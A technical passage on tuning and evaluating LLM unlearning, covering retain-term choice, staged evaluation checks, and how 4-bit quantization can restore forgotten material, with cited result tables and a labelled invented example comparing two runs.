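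To choose the final checkpoint, the company measures how closely each one's continuations match the publisher's articles, since it can't rely on the customer-record questions. When retraining is too expensive, the match on similar articles published after training serves as a rough standard. Among the checkpoints that copy no more than this standard, the company keeps the one with the best retained performance.

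The same company later wants to remove hazardous biology from a general chat model. This model learned the subject in pretraining, so the company has no retrained model to imitate and no original retain set. It starts with a short run without the retain term (λ = 0) on a temporary copy. The forget documents should become less likely, and accuracy on a separate set of hazardous questions should start to fall. If only the documents become less likely, training on the forget data isn't removing the knowledge that the questions test. The company should then try question-answer data before spending time on the retain term.

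If accuracy falls, the company builds a retain set from WikiText, harmless biology and ordinary requests, and has a biologist review the borderline material. The KL penalty becomes the first choice of retain term. As in the earlier tuning procedure, the company measures the penalty's gradient after a few forget updates on a copy of the model and centres a wide sweep on the result. A peak learning rate of 4 × 10^-6 and 125 updates are sensible starting values, because Li and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both used them on WMDP.

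The company also sets a new target. On about 1,270 four-choice questions, a model guessing at random would score between roughly 22.6% and 27.4% in 95 of 100 tests. Differences within this range don't justify more damage to retained knowledge, so a checkpoint at 27% with good retention is better than one at 25% with poor retention. A score well below the range may mean the model can still identify the correct answers but selects others.

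The MMLU average can hide large losses in individual subjects. MMLU covers 57 subjects, so if unlearning cut accuracy by 30 points in two of them, the average would fall by only about one point. The company should therefore set separate minimum scores for biology, medicine and general knowledge before it compares values of the retain weight λ. If only biology falls below its minimum, the company should first try adding more harmless biology to the retain set, since a larger λ would mostly give more weight to text the model is already unlikely to forget.

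## Checking the unlearned model

Scores for an unlearned model mean little without scores on the same tests for the original model and, where one exists, the retrained model. Developers should also test the version that users will receive. Many developers quantize a model before release, storing its weights at lower precision to save memory. Rounding the weights can bring forgotten text back, so these developers need to repeat every test after quantizing.

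### The checks in order

Testing starts with the forget set, because a model that can still produce its content needs more unlearning before the other results matter. The tester can first run MUSE's verbatim test, which Shi and colleagues score with ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order.

A test for copied text misses facts that the model can still state in other words. The tester should ask for each fact in several ways, such as a direct question, a rewording, a reversed question and a sentence with a blank to fill. A fact counts as still present if the model produces it in response to any of these prompts.

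Testing with only one type of question can make a model seem to have forgotten more than it has. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested models that had unlearned famous people. Training a model to reply that it didn't know lowered its score on direct questions from 76.4 to 25.7, but lowered its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences only from 85.9 to 76.6. A model unlearned with GA scored 27.6 on direct questions and 51.2 on adversarial prompts.

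If users will get randomly sampled answers, testing one answer per question isn't enough to tell whether the model still reveals a fact. If a fact appears in 5% of answers, it has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20 samples and a 95% chance in 60.

The next check uses the retain data from training. If the model scores low, the retain term isn't preserving performance even on its own training data, perhaps because of a coding error or a low weight. A high score is weak evidence that the model has kept its other abilities, because retain cross-entropy trains the model on this text. On the Harry Potter books, Zhang and colleagues tried a variant of GA with cross-entropy that used a higher learning rate and a retain weight of 400. The score on questions about the retain set rose from 44.2 to 49.3, but the score on a general trivia test fell from 6.7 to 0.0.

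The third check uses data of the same kind that the developer held out of unlearning, such as other customers' records or other news articles. It shows whether the model has kept its knowledge of such text or has only memorized the retain set.

The fourth check should use unseen neighbour data, with questions about subjects that don't appear in the retain set. In the SUITE experiments, testing only on the training questions would have missed the damage that NPO did.

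The fifth check, of general ability and fluency, needs a test on which the original model does well enough for damage to show. The original model for the books corpus scored only 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. After unlearning with RMU, it scored 29.8%, but its fluency score, which measures how varied its word sequences are, fell from 573 to 69, and its trivia score fell to zero. Random words would get a high fluency score, so someone should also read a sample of answers.

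The last check is membership inference, which matters mainly when privacy is the aim. It needs unseen text that matches the forget set in subject, style and date. In MUSE, Shi and colleagues use an attack based on the least likely tokens in each passage, because a model usually gives even these a fairly high probability if it has trained on the passage. They accept a leakage score between −5% and 5%. On their news corpus, neither retain term produced a score close to that range.

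### Signs and first corrections

| Failure | Sign | Likely cause | First correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse | Repeated or meaningless words, with nearly every score close to zero | An unbounded forget loss, or too high a learning rate | Replace GA with NPO, or halve the learning rate if the run already uses NPO |
| Too little forgetting under a strong KL penalty | Forget and retain scores both stay near the original model's | The penalty outweighs the forget loss | Cut λ to a third |
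| Memorized retain set under cross-entropy | Loss falls on training passages and rises on held-out ones | Too many passes over too little text | Use an earlier checkpoint, then add new retained text |
| Damaged neighbouring knowledge | Training retain questions hold up, but unseen neighbour questions don't | The retain set doesn't cover that knowledge | Add varied neighbour data |
| Forget text made unusually improbable | The model finds forget text less likely than similar unseen text | Forgetting went too far | Use an earlier checkpoint |

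A forget score of zero can mean successful forgetting or collapse, so it's worth checking whether the model still writes fluently. If the model forgets too little under a KL penalty, a short run with λ = 0 helps find the cause. If the model forgets the text in that run, the penalty was too strong; otherwise, the problem is the forget loss or the learning rate, as can happen when NPO's updates fade too early on long passages.

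If unlearning has made the forget text less likely than unseen text, using an earlier checkpoint often helps. The forget text is more likely than unseen text before unlearning, so the two must become about equally likely before the order reverses. The best checkpoint is one where the attack does about as well as it does on a retrained model, or about as well as chance if there isn't one. The checkpoint still has to pass the earlier checks, since a collapsed model can also have a leakage score near zero.

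### Scores before and after quantization

In their 2024 study, Zhang and colleagues unlearned MUSE's two corpora and then stored the models at 8 or 4 bits per weight. Most scores barely changed at 8 bits, but much of the forgotten material returned at 4 bits. For the methods with a retain term, they report that the average share of knowledge still present rose from 21% to 83%. All runs used a learning rate of 10^-5. Each cell below gives the score at full precision and then at 4 bits.

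| | Verbatim | Forget knowledge | Retain knowledge | Privacy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **News** | | | | |
| Original | 58.4 → 34.2 | 63.9 → 54.4 | 55.2 → 48.2 | −99.8 → −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.8 → 18.5 | 33.1 → 36.0 | 55.0 → 46.5 | 0.0 → −2.2 |
| GA | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 40.4 → 24.5 |
| GA + cross-entropy | 0.0 → 25.0 | 28.9 → 50.1 | 34.2 → 47.7 | 87.1 → −99.1 |
| GA + KL | 14.1 → 33.8 | 27.1 → 50.9 | 23.1 → 45.8 | −91.6 → −99.8 |
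| NPO | 0.0 → 16.2 | 0.0 → 25.4 | 0.0 → 27.9 | 14.5 → −71.6 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 0.3 → 33.2 | 46.1 → 51.4 | 38.6 → 48.2 | 107.2 → −99.8 |
| NPO + KL | 16.6 → 34.1 | 36.6 → 53.7 | 33.3 → 48.8 | −94.0 → −99.8 |
| **Books** | | | | |
| Original | 99.8 → 85.3 | 59.4 → 36.8 | 66.9 → 50.5 | −57.5 → −60.1 |
| Retrained | 14.3 → 13.6 | 28.9 → 24.1 | 74.5 → 62.0 | 0.0 → −3.2 |
| GA | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | −24.9 → −30.1 |
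| GA + cross-entropy | 0.0 → 17.9 | 2.9 → 33.7 | 44.2 → 51.9 | −56.5 → −35.2 |
| GA + KL | 13.0 → 75.6 | 15.1 → 34.6 | 33.7 → 51.3 | −40.8 → −60.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 → 7.0 | 0.0 → 5.3 | 0.0 → 17.8 | −22.6 → −46.9 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 0.4 → 66.0 | 13.4 → 31.9 | 58.6 → 53.2 | −42.6 → −60.8 |
| NPO + KL | 12.4 → 70.9 | 13.7 → 34.2 | 35.1 → 50.4 | −40.7 → −60.1 |

The quantized original model is the right comparison for the 4-bit scores. Quantization alone lowered its verbatim score on news to 34.2. NPO with KL scored 34.1 after quantization, so almost all the copying came back. NPO with cross-entropy did little better, at 33.2. Two more elaborate 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, gave similar results on news.

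Retain knowledge rose after quantization in seven of the eight runs with a retain term, even though quantization had mostly undone the unlearning. Judged by that score alone, quantization would seem to have improved the model. With cross-entropy on news, the leakage score also moved from one extreme to the other.

### Why small weight changes disappear

A simple form of quantization rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ. With N bits,

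```
Q(w) = Δ · round( w / Δ ),     Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)
```

If the largest weight in a block is 0.8, the quantization step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight from 0.123 to 0.119. Both values round to 0.1 at 4 bits, so quantization erases the change. At 8 bits they round to 0.125 and 0.119, so they remain different.

*QUAIL* (2026) warns that a change smaller than half a step may well disappear in this way. A small change can still survive if the weight is close to the boundary between two stored values. If weights are spread evenly between boundaries, a change of 0.004 with a step of 0.1 moves 4% of them across a boundary. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that typical updates were 47 to 828 times smaller than the narrowest step in NF4, a common 4-bit format. By the same reasoning, about 2% of the weights or fewer would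 get a new stored value.

But each weight that crosses a rounding boundary moves by a full step. In the example, 4% of the weights move by 0.1, so the average change is still 0.004. Quantization therefore replaces many small changes with a few large ones. We can't predict how much knowledge will return just by counting the lost changes, because that also depends on how well the forgetting holds up under quantization.

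The most recent explanation, from September 2026, focuses on this tolerance. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue that unlearning ends in a narrow valley, where small changes to the weights undo the forgetting. If a valley has curvature h, moving a distance δ from its bottom raises the loss by about ½hδ². With δ = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.5 if h is 100 but by only 0.005 if h is 1. The researchers moved a model's weights in two random directions and found that the valley for forgetting was much narrower than the one for retained text.

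The plot is suggestive, but it shows only one example, and quantization errors don't follow random directions. The theorem doesn't explain the valley either, because its forget loss rises as the model forgets, whereas in the plots a low loss means successful forgetting.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They rounded a small set of sensitive weights, about 0.1% of the total, while computing the forget loss, so that the model learned to forget despite the rounding. They also updated only the layers that mattered most for forgetting. The table compares this method with SURE, the 2024 study's remedy, which trains selected modules at a higher learning rate. The scores are for news at 4 bits and are listed in the order verbatim, forget knowledge and retain knowledge.

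| | No remedy | SURE | Simulated rounding and selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA + cross-entropy | 25.0 / 50.1 / 47.7 | 21.2 / 34.6 / 32.0 | 21.1 / 28.3 / 32.8 |
| GA + KL | 33.8 / 50.9 / 45.8 | 19.3 / 34.6 / 32.5 | 22.2 / 33.0 / 38.9 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 33.2 / 51.4 / 48.2 | 21.1 / 35.9 / 32.0 | 21.8 / 34.3 / 37.2 |
| NPO + KL | 34.1 / 53.7 / 48.8 | 19.1 / 29.3 / 30.7 | 22.9 / 29.3 / 31.6 |

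Both remedies bring the forget scores close to those of the quantized retrained model, but retain knowledge is well below that model's 46.5. The scores without a remedy are identical to the 2024 scores, so they don't count as an independent replication.

### Does staying close to the original make it worse?

A retain term limits how much unlearning changes the model, and quantization can erase small changes. On this reasoning, unlearning should be less likely to survive quantization with the KL penalty than with cross-entropy, because the KL penalty directly penalizes differences from the original model.

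Sadhu and colleagues turn the first part of this argument into a formula. If the retain loss may rise by at most ε and the update is spread over n weights with average sensitivity F, each weight can change by at most about

```
√( 2ε / (n · F) )
```

With ε = 0.02, F = 1 and 8 billion weights, the formula gives 2.2 × 10^-6, about 380 times smaller than the NF4 step. It applies to any retain term that holds the loss down, so it gives no reason to single out KL. It also assumes the update is spread evenly across the weights. A weight with no effect on retained text can move much further, because both retain terms limit changes in the model's predictions, not in its weights.

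Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after it had unlearned hazardous biology had mixed effects. Accuracy on the hazardous questions rose from 26.0% to 31.0% when the unlearning method was gradient ascent (GA), but fell from 44.3% to 42.3% when it was negative preference optimization (NPO). The experiments didn't compare the cross-entropy and KL retain terms.

In the 2024 scores, the KL model had a higher forget score at 4 bits than the cross-entropy model in all eight pairs. But six of the gaps are smaller than 5 points, and the two large ones are both for verbatim copying after GA. Quantization raised the score more with KL in only four of the eight pairs. The books results are also a poor test, because the retain weights were 100 and 300 for cross-entropy but 2 for KL. Some of the full-precision books scores also differ between tables in the same paper; for example, the verbatim score for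 GA with KL is 13.0 in one and 23.8 in another.

A separate set of runs with the same methods gave a very different result. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, describe quantization as undoing unlearning, but most of their forget scores fell at 4 bits:

| | Verbatim | Forget knowledge | Retain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **News** | | | |
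| Original | 56.9 → 46.4 | 63.7 → 55.1 | 55.2 → 49.7 |
| GA + cross-entropy | 52.2 → 42.1 | 57.0 → 48.2 | 49.6 → 40.1 |
| GA + KL | 49.0 → 43.4 | 63.1 → 53.2 | 52.1 → 44.2 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 26.9 → 23.9 | 52.1 → 47.6 | 48.9 → 44.0 |
| NPO + KL | 24.0 → 22.1 | 45.8 → 46.8 | 48.1 → 44.8 |
| **Books** | | | |
| Original | 99.7 → 94.8 | 47.1 → 36.4 | 69.6 → 51.1 |
| GA + cross-entropy | 0.0 → 0.0 | 36.3 → 28.8 | 68.7 → 53.8 |
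| GA + KL | 0.0 → 0.0 | 34.6 → 23.6 | 62.1 → 44.1 |
| NPO + cross-entropy | 54.6 → 41.2 | 33.4 → 25.6 | 60.1 → 50.2 |
| NPO + KL | 51.4 → 38.7 | 31.2 → 26.0 | 60.3 → 48.5 |

Several of these models had forgotten little, so there was little to recover. That can't explain the GA runs on books, which stopped copying completely and didn't start again at 4 bits with either retain term. The learning rate might account for the difference from 2024, but the paper doesn't give it for these runs.

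None of these studies changes only the learning rate. The closest is the 2024 study's comparison of NPO with cross-entropy on books, where λ was 300 with and without SURE. SURE raised the learning rate tenfold, and the verbatim score at 4 bits fell from 66.0 to 0.0. But SURE also trained only a small share of the model's modules, so either change could be responsible. Abitante and colleagues combined LoRA with learning rates of at least 10^-4. In their GA run with KL on books, forgetting was complete and remained so at 4 bits, but LoRA changes the form of the update as well as its size.

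A higher learning rate doesn't seem essential. Wang and colleagues kept it at 10^-5 for GA with KL on news and set λ to 5, compared with 1 in the 2024 run. The verbatim score at 4 bits was still only 22.2, compared with 33.8. So a KL penalty doesn't have to make forgetting fragile, though it may make it slightly more so in ordinary runs.

Separating the two effects would require training models with each retain term at several learning rates, then matching them on forgetting and retention at full precision before quantizing them. It would also help to count the weights whose 4-bit values differ from the original model's.

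A developer should quantize each promising checkpoint before choosing one. If forgotten text returns at 4 bits, storing the model in 8 bits is the simplest fix. If the model has to fit in 4 bits, the next thing to try is using LoRA at a higher learning rate and merging its matrices into the model before quantization.

### Choosing between two runs

Suppose a company has used NPO to make a model unlearn a set of news articles, with cross-entropy as the retain term in run A and KL in run B, and will release the model quantized to 4 bits. The numbers below are invented. Every row except the first describes the quantized models.

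| | Original | Retrained | Run A: cross-entropy | Run B: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied forget text, full precision | 58 | 20 | 16 | 15 |
| Copied forget text | 40 | 18 | 17 | 29 |
| Forget facts recalled in any phrasing, % | 64 | 22 | 45 | 27 |
| Retain questions used in training | 61 | 62 | 72 | 59 |
| Unseen questions of the same kind | 57 | 57 | 53 | 55 |
| Unseen neighbour questions | 56 | 56 | 50 | 53 |
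| General knowledge | 60 | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| Forget text less likely than unseen text, % of pairs | 3 | 50 | 91 | 24 |

Run A scores far higher than run B on the retain questions used in training, but slightly lower on unseen ones. The company should ignore the 72 and set its minimum scores on the three rows below it. If it accepts losses of up to 6 points on those rows, both runs qualify.

If a publisher has complained about copying, the company should choose run A, which after quantization copies no more than the retrained model. At full precision, run B would have been the better choice because it copies about as much as A and keeps more knowledge.

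If the articles contain private details about someone, run B is better because it reveals far fewer of the facts when questions are reworded. Run B would also be better if they contained hazardous knowledge, although the company would then have no retrained model for comparison. In either case, B may need more unlearning before release because 27% of the facts are still recoverable.

If the company has to hide that it ever trained on the articles, neither run is good enough, because the forget text is too improbable in run A and still too probable in run B. The company could look for an earlier checkpoint of A or train B for longer, aiming for a value near 50% in the last row, and then repeat the other checks on the quantized model.
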